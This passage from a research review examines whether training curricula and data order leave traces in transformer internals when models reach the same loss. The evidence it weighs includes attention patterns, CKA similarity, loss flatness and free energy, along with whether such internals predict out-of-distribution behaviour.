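The losses match more closely in an experiment that put artificial data before ordinary text. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a 14-layer model on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic. Each example contained premises, the steps derived so far and a conclusion to reach, and the model had to predict the next step. For example, it could derive "Q" from "P implies Q" and "P". The data covered 247 inference rules, and the researchers randomly renamed the symbols so that the model couldn't rely on particular letters.

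The researchers then discarded the input vectors for the logic symbols and the output matrix, and trained the rest of the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Anything the model retained from the logic stage had to be in its attention heads, feed-forward blocks or normalisation steps. Two other models started with bracket languages or simple algorithms for sorting and combining sets, and a baseline model was trained only on text.

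The losses in the table are the logarithms of the reported perplexities. Accuracy is the average over 17 language tasks.

| Data before the text | Final perplexity | Loss (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 2.414 | 77.3% |
| Sorting and set operations | 11.088 | 2.406 | 76.8% |
| Bracket languages | 11.074 | 2.405 | 80.3% |
| Formal logic | 11.074 | 2.405 | 87.4% |

All four losses are within 0.01 nats of each other. The model that started with brackets and the one that started with logic have the same perplexity to three decimal places, yet the logic model was 7.1 percentage points more accurate. The baseline trained on 2.5 billion fewer tokens than the other three models, but those three trained on about the same number, so training length can't explain the gap between the logic and bracket models.

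The selection of tasks is less fair to the baseline. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with artificial data reached 80 per cent accuracy, so they would have left out any task that only the baseline had mastered. This rule doesn't favour logic over brackets, though, so it affects the comparison between those two much less.

The difference barely showed on BLiMP, a general grammar test made up of pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model is correct if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. All four models reached about 80 per cent accuracy within 10 to 25 billion tokens of text, and their scores stayed close after that.

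An average over BLiMP can still hide differences on particular constructions. Elgaar and Amiri report the final accuracy of their models on individual parts of the test. The table includes one part on which verb variation did well and one on which frequency did badly, in per cent:

| Test and data order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about an object, verb variation | 54.6 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 82.2 |
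| Questions about an object, random | 42.4 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Superlative quantifiers, frequency | 35.5 | 62.6 | 43.8 | 80.5 | 89.1 |
| Superlative quantifiers, random | 61.9 | 63.1 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |

In the first comparison, verb variation is ahead by an average of about 9 points, nearly all of it from the three smallest models. In the second, frequency order is about 14 points behind random order, although it is slightly ahead at the largest size. Elgaar and Amiri suggest that frequency order started with so much code that it delayed the kind of prose from which models learn about quantifiers.

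These are selected results, however, and they vary a lot between model sizes. On another part of BLiMP, about the word "only", the frequency models scored 70.0 per cent at 31 million parameters, 26.6 at 70 million and 71.7 at 160 million. A smooth effect of data order wouldn't produce such jumps, so some of the differences in the table may come from the random seed.

### Similarity between trained models

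Cheng and colleagues used CKA to compare the baseline's hidden vectors with those of the other three models at the last token of each of 15,000 held-out texts. The logic model was the least similar to the baseline, particularly in layers 4 to 9. The bracket model had the same perplexity as the logic model but was more similar to the baseline, so a difference in loss doesn't explain the logic model's lower similarity.

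A difference in seed could explain the result, because the comparison has only one model per type of initial data, and Bali and colleagues found the most variation between seeds in the middle layers. Interpreting the result requires a seed baseline, such as the CKA between two models trained only on text with different seeds.

The logic model's vectors were also concentrated along fewer directions than the other models', which can lower CKA even if the models contain much of the same information. But the logic model also differed in practice, as it could lose about a third of its weights and still match the complete baseline. When Cheng and colleagues removed 40 per cent, its performance fell by 14.4 per cent, compared with an average of 26.8 per cent for the other two models that had started with artificial data.

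Concentration can accompany either better or worse performance. In Dini and colleagues' encoders, it came with higher perplexity and weaker probe results, while in the logic model it came with better skills at nearly the same loss as the others.

Schulz and colleagues had enough runs to measure variation between seeds. They trained 30 tiny transformers from scratch on a grammar for simple Python-like code, and another 30 on one of its subgrammars first and the full grammar afterwards. Within each group, they calculated the CKA of the attention blocks' outputs for all 435 pairs of models, and did the same for the feed-forward blocks. These are the averages on strings from the full grammar:

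| Model and length of subgrammar stage | Attention, from scratch | Attention, subgrammar first | Feed-forward, from scratch | Feed-forward, subgrammar first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 10 epochs | 0.258 | 0.281 | 0.535 | 0.534 |
| 2 layers, 20 epochs | 0.249 | 0.303 | 0.535 | 0.511 |
| 4 layers, 10 epochs | 0.249 | 0.323 | 0.469 | 0.491 |

The subgrammar stage made the attention outputs more similar between seeds in all three settings, but had no consistent effect on the feed-forward blocks. For the four-layer models, the paper lists an 8.3 per cent increase in attention similarity, but the values it reports rise from 0.249 to 0.323, an increase of about 30 per cent.

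These comparisons are all within groups, like D(R, R) and D(C, C) in the permutation test, so they don't show how much models with the subgrammar stage differ from models without it. The increase may also have come from what the heads passed on rather than where they attended.

Unequal loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Starting with a subgrammar lowered the final loss only in the smaller models, yet the largest increase in similarity was in the four-layer models. The models seem to have retained some effect of the first stage. In the attention layers of the pretrained models, vectors for strings from the subgrammar clustered more tightly and were better separated from vectors for strings without it. This analysis included only the top quarter of the seeds, so the result may not hold for a typical run.

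### The missing measurements of attention

Fu's study compared attention patterns in GPT-2 trained on a four-stage curriculum and GPT-2 trained conventionally. It reports that the curriculum model's average attention entropy was 2.04 per cent higher and its mean attention distance 4.86 per cent greater, which means it spread its attention slightly more evenly and attended to tokens slightly further back.

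However, the curriculum model performed worse, with a final success rate of 0.21 compared with 0.32 for the conventional model. The two models also trained for different lengths of time, which can change attention entropy. The small differences in attention could therefore come from the models' stage of learning, their training length, their seeds or the curriculum.

The statistical test can't resolve this because it counts 288 heads as separate samples. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the samples come from only two models, one per training method. There is no baseline for how much models trained the same way differ between random seeds.

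Existing Pythia models would allow a better test. Elgaar and Amiri trained models on curricula at the same sizes as van der Wal and colleagues' random-order runs, using the original Pythia settings and, at 14 million and 31 million parameters, three seeds per order. Measuring the distance between the two sets' attention patterns at checkpoints with matched loss would give a first estimate of the effect of data order, relative to the variation between seeds. The two sets of runs pack documents into training samples differently, so confirming the result would require random-order runs that use the same samples as the curricula.

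### The language-model studies compared

| Study | What changed | Loss matched? | Runs | Attention patterns measured? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elgaar and Amiri | Order of text and code, 14M to 1B parameters | No. Random-order loss worsened late in small models | Three per order at 14M and 31M | No | Same phases in all orders. Differences in stability shrank with model size |
| Dini and colleagues | Order of Italian sentences | Roughly, for the Read-IT orders only | Three per curriculum and 30 in random order, for each type of model | No | Vectors encoded the sorting criterion more clearly. Encoders changed more than decoders |
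| Schulz and colleagues | Subgrammar before full grammar | No. Smaller models ended with a lower loss | 30 per group | No, only the outputs of attention blocks | Attention outputs became more similar between seeds |
| Cheng and colleagues | Artificial data before text | Nearly, within 0.01 nats | One model per type of initial data | No | Logic gave better skills and different middle layers |
| Fu | Four-stage curriculum for GPT-2 | No. Success was 0.21 against 0.32 | 288 heads, as many as two models have | Yes | Entropy rose by 2.04% and mean distance by 4.86%, with no seed baseline |

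## Do internal differences predict behaviour on unfamiliar data?

Internal differences sometimes predict behaviour on unfamiliar data. Attention patterns on familiar data can reveal which of two rules a small transformer will follow on unfamiliar data, even when the model doesn't depend on those patterns to apply the rule. The models in these experiments differed in seed, size, training settings or training data, but not in a planned curriculum, so they provide only indirect evidence about curricula.

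In 2020, McCoy, Min and Linzen reported "large variability in generalization" among BERT models with similar test performance. In their 2023 paper, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja and colleagues looked for a sign of such differences by testing whether the loss stays low along the straight line between two models' parameters.

### Which rule did the bracket models learn?

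Li and colleagues looked at the attention patterns of the 270 bracket classifiers from the first section for signs of whether each one followed the counting rule or the nesting rule. The counting rule only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the nesting rule also checks their order. The rules agree on every training string but disagree on strings such as `()))((`, which has three brackets of each kind, but two of the closing brackets come too early.

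The models had one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three weight decay settings. Each was trained on the same 200,000 strings five times. For the OOD test, Li and colleagues used 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but faulty nesting. All of these strings are False under the nesting rule, so a model's nesting accuracy is the share it labels False. A model that follows the counting rule perfectly labels them all True and scores 0 per cent.

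Sixty-six models scored exactly 0, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, scored at least 90 per cent. Eighteen one-layer models followed neither rule and labelled a string True if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have done this on familiar strings, where the shortcut would mislabel half of the False examples. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data. All 18 were trained without weight decay, which may remove such remnants.

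Data order can also influence which rule a model learns. With the other settings fixed, changing the random shuffle affected nesting accuracy about as much as changing the starting values. In the most extreme cases, either change moved accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. However, random shuffles can't show whether a particular kind of order, such as easy strings first, favours nesting.

### Heads that track the nesting

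The classifiers give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the attention weights from that marker. They called a position a violation if there had been more closing than opening brackets up to that point. The table shows the violations in `()))((` and invented attention weights for two heads, leaving out any weight on the markers:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
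|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `)` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Violation? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Head that favours violations | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Head that favours other positions | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Both heads track violations, because a threshold of 0.20 separates the violations from the other positions. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if some threshold does this on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both kinds of position. They found two main types:

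- Violation-detecting heads always favour the violations.
- Sign-matching heads favour the violations if the whole string has more closing than opening brackets, and the other positions if it doesn't.

Among the models with hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type, 9 per cent only the violation-detecting type, and 8 per cent both. No model had a hierarchical head in its first layer. The one-layer models therefore had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

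### Predictions for unseen models

The simplest prediction is that a model will follow the nesting rule if at least one of its heads is hierarchical on familiar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head had a nesting accuracy above 50 per cent. Of all the models above this threshold, 68 per cent had such a head, so this prediction missed about a third of them.

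Li and colleagues also tested the predictors on models they had not used for fitting. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Basis of the prediction | New models, familiar settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
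| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For the middle column, they fitted the predictors to 150 random models and tested them on the other 120. These scores make attention look like a better predictor than it is, because about a third of the test models had one layer, which made them easy to classify. The settings alone scored even higher, since depth and weight decay largely determined which rule a model learned.

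The last column shows the results of a harder test. Li and colleagues left out all 30 models with a given depth and weight decay and made predictions for them from the rest. Attention still had some predictive value in this test, but the settings were almost useless. Only six combinations included both nesting and non-nesting models, so these averages are fairly uncertain.

A developer who has already tested many models trained on a curriculum may be able to predict how the next one will behave from the curriculum alone. Attention would be more useful for an untested curriculum. The developer might not need to understand the heads, because the general statistics predicted behaviour as well as the hierarchical heads did. These statistics, which include the largest attention weight and the weight on the last tenth of the string, take no account of nesting.

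### Why flattening attention can help

Li and colleagues then made attention uniform in every head at once. If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, this should lower nesting accuracy. It did in models whose heads detected violations in the unfamiliar strings. In models whose heads were sign-matching on those strings, nesting accuracy rose, although both types of head were associated with the nesting rule. Replacing each head's pattern with its average pattern gave similar results, and so did making attention uniform in one head at a time, though the effects were smaller.

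A head can be common in nesting models and still work against the rule. Take these invented figures:

| Models | Nesting accuracy | After flattening |
|---|---|---|
| With a sign-matching head | 80% | 88% |
| Without one | 30% | 32% |

The 50-point difference between the two groups makes the head a good predictor, but it does not measure the head's effect within a model. Removing the head's pattern raises accuracy by 8 points. Training that leads to the nesting rule may also tend to produce the head, without the rule depending on it.

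The head might interfere by missing the nesting violations in the test strings. These strings all have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head attends to the positions where nothing is wrong, and its output may resemble that for a correctly nested string. Flat attention would include the violations in the average, and the theory of bracket languages shows that a transformer can track nesting this way. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that sign-matching heads are either side effects of learning the nesting rule or components that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Weight decay made these heads more common, so they are probably not remnants of early training.

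The result depends on which strings are used to classify the heads. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, flattening tended to lower nesting accuracy for both types. The evidence that sign-matching heads suppress the rule therefore applies to heads that are sign-matching on unfamiliar strings. Those heads also predict nesting, but identifying them requires the unfamiliar strings.

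Flattening lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. Its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components can replace the missing attention on familiar data but fail on unfamiliar data. A researcher who compared two curricula only by ablation on familiar data could therefore wrongly conclude that a difference in attention is harmless.

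### Forming English questions

In a second experiment, 79 language models learned to turn statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In the familiar sentences, the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so a model can move either to the front. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the two rules give different results:

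- Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"
- Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

This test better separates the effect of internals from that of settings, because all the models had the same design, with six layers of eight heads, and differed essentially only in their starting values and random data order. All were perfectly accurate on familiar sentences.

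Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of their weight on the main auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had such a head. Of these, 76 per cent usually moved the main auxiliary on unfamiliar sentences, and they made up 85 per cent of all the models that did so. These percentages correspond to the following numbers of models:

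| | Usually moves the main auxiliary | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The head is therefore informative but far from decisive. About 67 per cent of all the models usually moved the main auxiliary, so finding the head in a model raises the estimated chance that it does so by only 9 points. Not finding the head changes the estimate more, lowering it to 40 per cent. The AUROC on held-out models was 0.76.

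Flattening these heads lowered the probability of the main auxiliary on unfamiliar sentences by an average of 0.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 0.4). Accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The heads predict the rule, but there was no sign in this test that they help to apply it. So the opposite effect of sign-matching heads is not a general feature of predictive heads.

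### Predicting individual errors

Other researchers have had more success with features that do affect the output. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a given question correctly. They used five kinds of task, including answering multiple-choice questions and completing a sentence with the name that occurs only once. They created unfamiliar inputs by making changes that shouldn't affect the answer. For instance, when the model had to judge whether a price was within a range, replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the model's accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent.

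Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model has computed an intermediate value in its usual way. In the names task, this value is the position of the correct name, first or second:

1. Use sentences that the model completes correctly to find the directions in the residual stream that represent the position.
2. Run the model on a new sentence and save the part of its hidden vector that lies along these directions.
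3. Insert this part into a run on a sentence that the model is known to complete correctly.
4. Check whether the output changes as expected. If the model chose the second name in the new sentence, it should now choose the second name in the known one.
5. Repeat with several known sentences. The share of expected outputs is the score.

If the rows of Q are the chosen directions, scaled to length 1 and perpendicular to each other, the patched vector is

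h = (I − QᵀQ)h_known + QᵀQh_new

QᵀQ keeps only the part of a vector along the chosen directions, and I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. A high score suggests that the new sentence produced a normal value for the position, so the answer is probably correct. The method does not need examples of wrong answers.

The table shows AUROC values for four of the ten OOD tests, where the task is now to rank correct answers above wrong ones. The confidence score is based on the probabilities the model gives to its output tokens, and its values come from the best of the four versions Huang and colleagues tried.

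| Task and change | Confidence score | Probe on other features | Probe on causal features | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 0.631 | 0.556 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Names, different language | 0.767 | 0.541 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.837 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, added distraction | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

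Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests. Part of its advantage may come from the method rather than the features, so comparing the two probes is a fairer way to judge whether causal features are better. Across the ten tests, the probes averaged 0.78 on causal features and 0.68 on the others. Causal features did better in seven tests and worse in three, by margins that ranged from slight to clear.

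The advantage was small on multiple-choice questions, where the subjects vary widely and Huang and colleagues knew only part of how the model finds the answer. Some early-layer features had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The results are compatible because the two studies addressed different questions. Huang and colleagues compared inputs within one model to predict which answers would be wrong, while Li and colleagues compared models to find out which rule each had learned. An unused head can't cause an error on a particular sentence, but its presence can still show what kind of training run produced the model.

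Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. If this claim also covers comparisons between models, the question-forming models are evidence against it, because their heads helped predict behaviour but had no detectable effect on it. The sign-matching heads are a weaker counterexample, because flattening them does change the output, though not in the expected direction.

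A study of curricula compares models, so it is closer to the work on brackets and questions. Causal tests would still help predict which inputs a model will get wrong and explain why its attention predicts a rule.

### Flatness at equal loss

Some predictors don't use attention. Liu and colleagues pretrained models that had nearly equal loss but differed in usefulness, and found that the flatness of the loss minimum accounted for much of the difference. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter. A lower trace means a flatter minimum. If the loss near a minimum is a² + 4b², for example, the second derivatives are 2 and 8, so the trace is 10.

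One of their comparisons kept the model's design fixed. They trained one transformer normally and gave another an extra objective that made its representations less useful for later tasks. They also tested a lookup table that represented each text only by the correct probabilities for the missing word. A linear probe then had to recover hidden grammatical categories from each representation:

| Representation | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
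|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had the lowest possible loss and the worst results. On a third task, the normally trained model was 55.7 per cent accurate with a trace of 8.0, while the model with the extra objective was 50.2 per cent accurate with a trace of 19.3. The trace fell and accuracy rose as training continued after the loss levelled off.

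Liu and colleagues explain this with the noise in training. Even a perfect language model can't predict every word, so its gradients continue to vary between batches after it reaches the minimum loss. At such a minimum, the covariance of this noise equals the Hessian, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. They prove that, with very small steps, ordinary gradient descent then drifts through the set of minima according to

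dθ/dt = −¼ ∇Tr(H)

where H is the Hessian and the gradient is restricted to directions that stay within the set. The parameters therefore move towards flatter minima without any change in loss. The proof assumes that the minima form a smooth, connected set, and it covers a simpler optimiser than the one in the experiments.

A second proof links flatness to performance on unfamiliar data for a one-layer transformer that fills in a missing bracket. Many solutions have zero loss on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The flattest one averages evenly over the string and counts the brackets, which also works on random strings after the output layer is retrained on a few of them. Other solutions do the original task using random features unrelated to the count.

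The proof doesn't imply that flatness always favours the rule a developer wants. In Li and colleagues' experiment, weight decay made counting more common in models with one or three layers but nesting more common in those with two. Which solution is simplest may depend on the model's design. Most of Liu and colleagues' experiments tested new tasks on familiar data, so they provide little evidence about OOD behaviour.

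### The free-energy criterion

Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, propose a related measure for choosing a checkpoint to fine-tune. It is based on how many sets of parameters near the checkpoint also have a low loss. The free energy of a checkpoint is

F = −log ∫ exp(−nβK(w)) φ(w) dw

The integral covers the parameters w close to the checkpoint. K(w) is the training loss minus a constant that doesn't depend on the model, n is the number of training examples, φ is a weighting of the parameters chosen in advance, and β sets how heavily the loss counts. The integral is large, and the free energy therefore low, if many nearby parameters have a low loss. For large n, the free energy is approximately

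F ≈ nβK + λ log n

where λ is the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity whose refined version describes single heads. If two checkpoints have equal loss, the one with the lower λ has the lower free energy.

The formula also shows how closely the losses have to match. If n is one million, β is 1, and two checkpoints have coefficients of 50 and 60, the difference in complexity contributes 10 × 13.8 = 138 to the free energy. A difference in loss of only 0.00014 nats would cancel it. Complexity matters more when β is smaller.

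Calculating the free energy for a new task would require data from that task. Munn and Wei prove that, under certain conditions on how far the new data differ from the pretraining data, the free energy on the pretraining data limits the free energy on the new task. Their experiments varied the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum (how much earlier gradients influence each step). Checkpoints with a lower free energy were more accurate after fine-tuning, and free energy correlated more strongly with this accuracy than other measures taken from pretraining did.

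Researchers could calculate the free energy of two models that reached the same loss on different curricula. A difference would suggest that one model will adapt more easily, but it would not show which unfamiliar inputs the other will get wrong. Free energy, like Liu and colleagues' measure, concerns models after further training, whereas the bracket models received no training on the OOD strings.

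### Using the same pattern for new sentences

Another approach is to compare a single model's attention patterns on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Inducing Systematicity in Transformers by Attending to Structurally Quantized Embeddings* (Jiang, Zhou and Bansal, 2024) tests whether models that learn commands such as "walk around left", but see "jump" only on its own in training, can interpret "jump around left".

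A transformer trained on the original data, which had four basic verbs, used different attention patterns for "walk around left" and "jump around left" and was 3.7 per cent accurate on the new commands. When trained on 84 verbs and many more examples, it used nearly the same patterns for both and was 100 per cent accurate. The larger dataset could have improved accuracy in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the similar patterns caused the improvement.

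Jiang and colleagues therefore built a model, SQ-Transformer, that encourages similar patterns. It sorts words into classes by grammatical function and gives each class a shared vector. In one version, the queries and keys come from these shared vectors, while the values come from the individual words. If "walk" and "jump" are in the same class, the attention patterns for the two commands are identical, but the model can still tell the verbs apart. A softer version penalises differences between the outputs based on the shared vectors and those based on the original ones.

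These are the average accuracies on new combinations, over five seeds:

| Test | Ordinary transformer | SQ-Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| New verb, with twice as many verbs in training | 40.0% | 99.4% |
| New direction in a known structure | 69.5% | 99.6% |
| More varied English sentences | 82.6% | 83.4% |

The large gains in the first two tests support the idea that reusing an attention pattern helps a model generalise, at least for simple commands. But the shared vectors also directly encode which words belong together, which could help the model generalise independently of any effect on attention. The third test used the softer version and showed little gain.

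For models trained with different curricula, this suggests measuring how similar each model's attention is on familiar and unfamiliar sentences with the same structure. The measurement doesn't require correct answers for the unfamiliar sentences. It also doesn't require matching heads between models, because it compares each head only with itself.

### Different attention functions

The clearest contrast between familiar and unfamiliar text comes from an experiment that changed how heads calculate their weights. Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026), in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, replaced softmax with a sigmoid function in some or all of the heads of a small GPT-2 model. A softmax head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. A sigmoid head gives each token a separate weight between 0 and 1:

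weight = 1 / (1 + t·e⁻ˢ)

Here s is the token's scaled score and t is the number of visible tokens. If all the scores are 0, each weight is 1/(1 + t), so the weights add up to t/(1 + t), which is close to 1 when t is large.

Kang and colleagues trained models with five different proportions of sigmoid heads, using the same five seeds and data orders for each. The table gives the perplexity of three versions on the kind of web text they had trained on and on four other kinds of text:

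| Text | 12 softmax heads per layer | 9 softmax, 3 sigmoid | 12 sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar web text | 21.26 | 21.26 | 21.79 |
| arXiv papers | 104.98 | 100.84 | 76.86 |
| Medical papers | 64.29 | 61.60 | 47.24 |
| Python code | 14.40 | 13.58 | 11.67 |
| Tweets | 133.65 | 138.60 | 152.92 |

The all-sigmoid model did slightly worse than the all-softmax model on familiar text and worse on tweets, but much better on long technical texts. Its loss was 0.025 nats higher on web text and 0.31 nats lower on arXiv papers. Its advantage on arXiv papers can't come from a better fit to the familiar data.

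The 12-softmax and 9:3 versions are much better matched, with losses on web text of 3.0568 and 3.0571. Based on the spread across the five seeds, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.001 to 0.002 nats, so the losses are equivalent for practical purposes. On the four unfamiliar texts, they differ by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats. The perplexity difference on arXiv papers is 4.1 points, not much larger than the standard deviations across seeds, 2.8 and 3.7. The largest gaps on unfamiliar text therefore come from models whose losses on web text were close but measurably different.

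Kang and colleagues also found that the entropy of sigmoid heads fell as the proportion of sigmoid heads grew, most sharply when no softmax heads remained. They measured this on the unfamiliar texts, so it doesn't show whether familiar data could have predicted how the heads behaved there. The experiment shows that a change in attention can matter much more on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. But a curriculum can't change the attention function, so its effect could be much smaller.

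### An error formula based on attention

In a very simple model, the OOD error can be calculated directly from the attention weights. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analyse a single softmax head that sees several inputs with their answers and has to answer one more input. The K possible inputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The answer to each is its dot product with a hidden vector that changes from prompt to prompt. The head should attend to earlier examples of the same input and copy their answer.

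Let α be the head's score for examples that match the query, and let βₙ be its score for examples of another input n. If the prompt contains each input equally often, the total weight on the matching examples is

a = e^α / (e^α + Σ e^βₙ)

The prediction is the average of the answers, weighted by attention. For a random hidden vector, its expected squared error is

(1 − a)² + Σ aₙ²

where aₙ is the weight on input n. With four possible inputs, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an error of 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12. Equal weights give 0.75, which is no better than guessing which example to copy.

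Deng and colleagues then calculate α and β for a trained head when the inputs change. If the new inputs are perpendicular to all the old ones, the scores are equal and the head does no better than chance. It can also fail on inputs that are mixtures of the old ones. Suppose the head was trained on (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new inputs are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). For the first query, their formula gives equal attention weights, so the head again does no better than chance, but for the second, the weights are as good as in training. The head has learned only what distinguishes the two original inputs, and (0.71, 0.71) contains equal amounts of both.

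They also tested the theory's predictions on BERT. After it was trained on sentence pairs from fiction, its error on government documents, telephone conversations and magazine articles tended to rise as the texts became less similar to the fiction. Its error on travel texts stayed about the same. These tests relate error to text similarity, so they don't show that BERT's attention weights caused the errors.

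The theory predicts errors on unfamiliar data but leaves out the order of the training data. It assumes that each training step uses the average loss over all possible prompts, so every run uses the same data at every step. The trained head's scores then depend only on the inputs, their number and the final loss. Extending the theory to curricula would require training data that change over time, and enough heads or layers for two models to reach the same loss with different attention.
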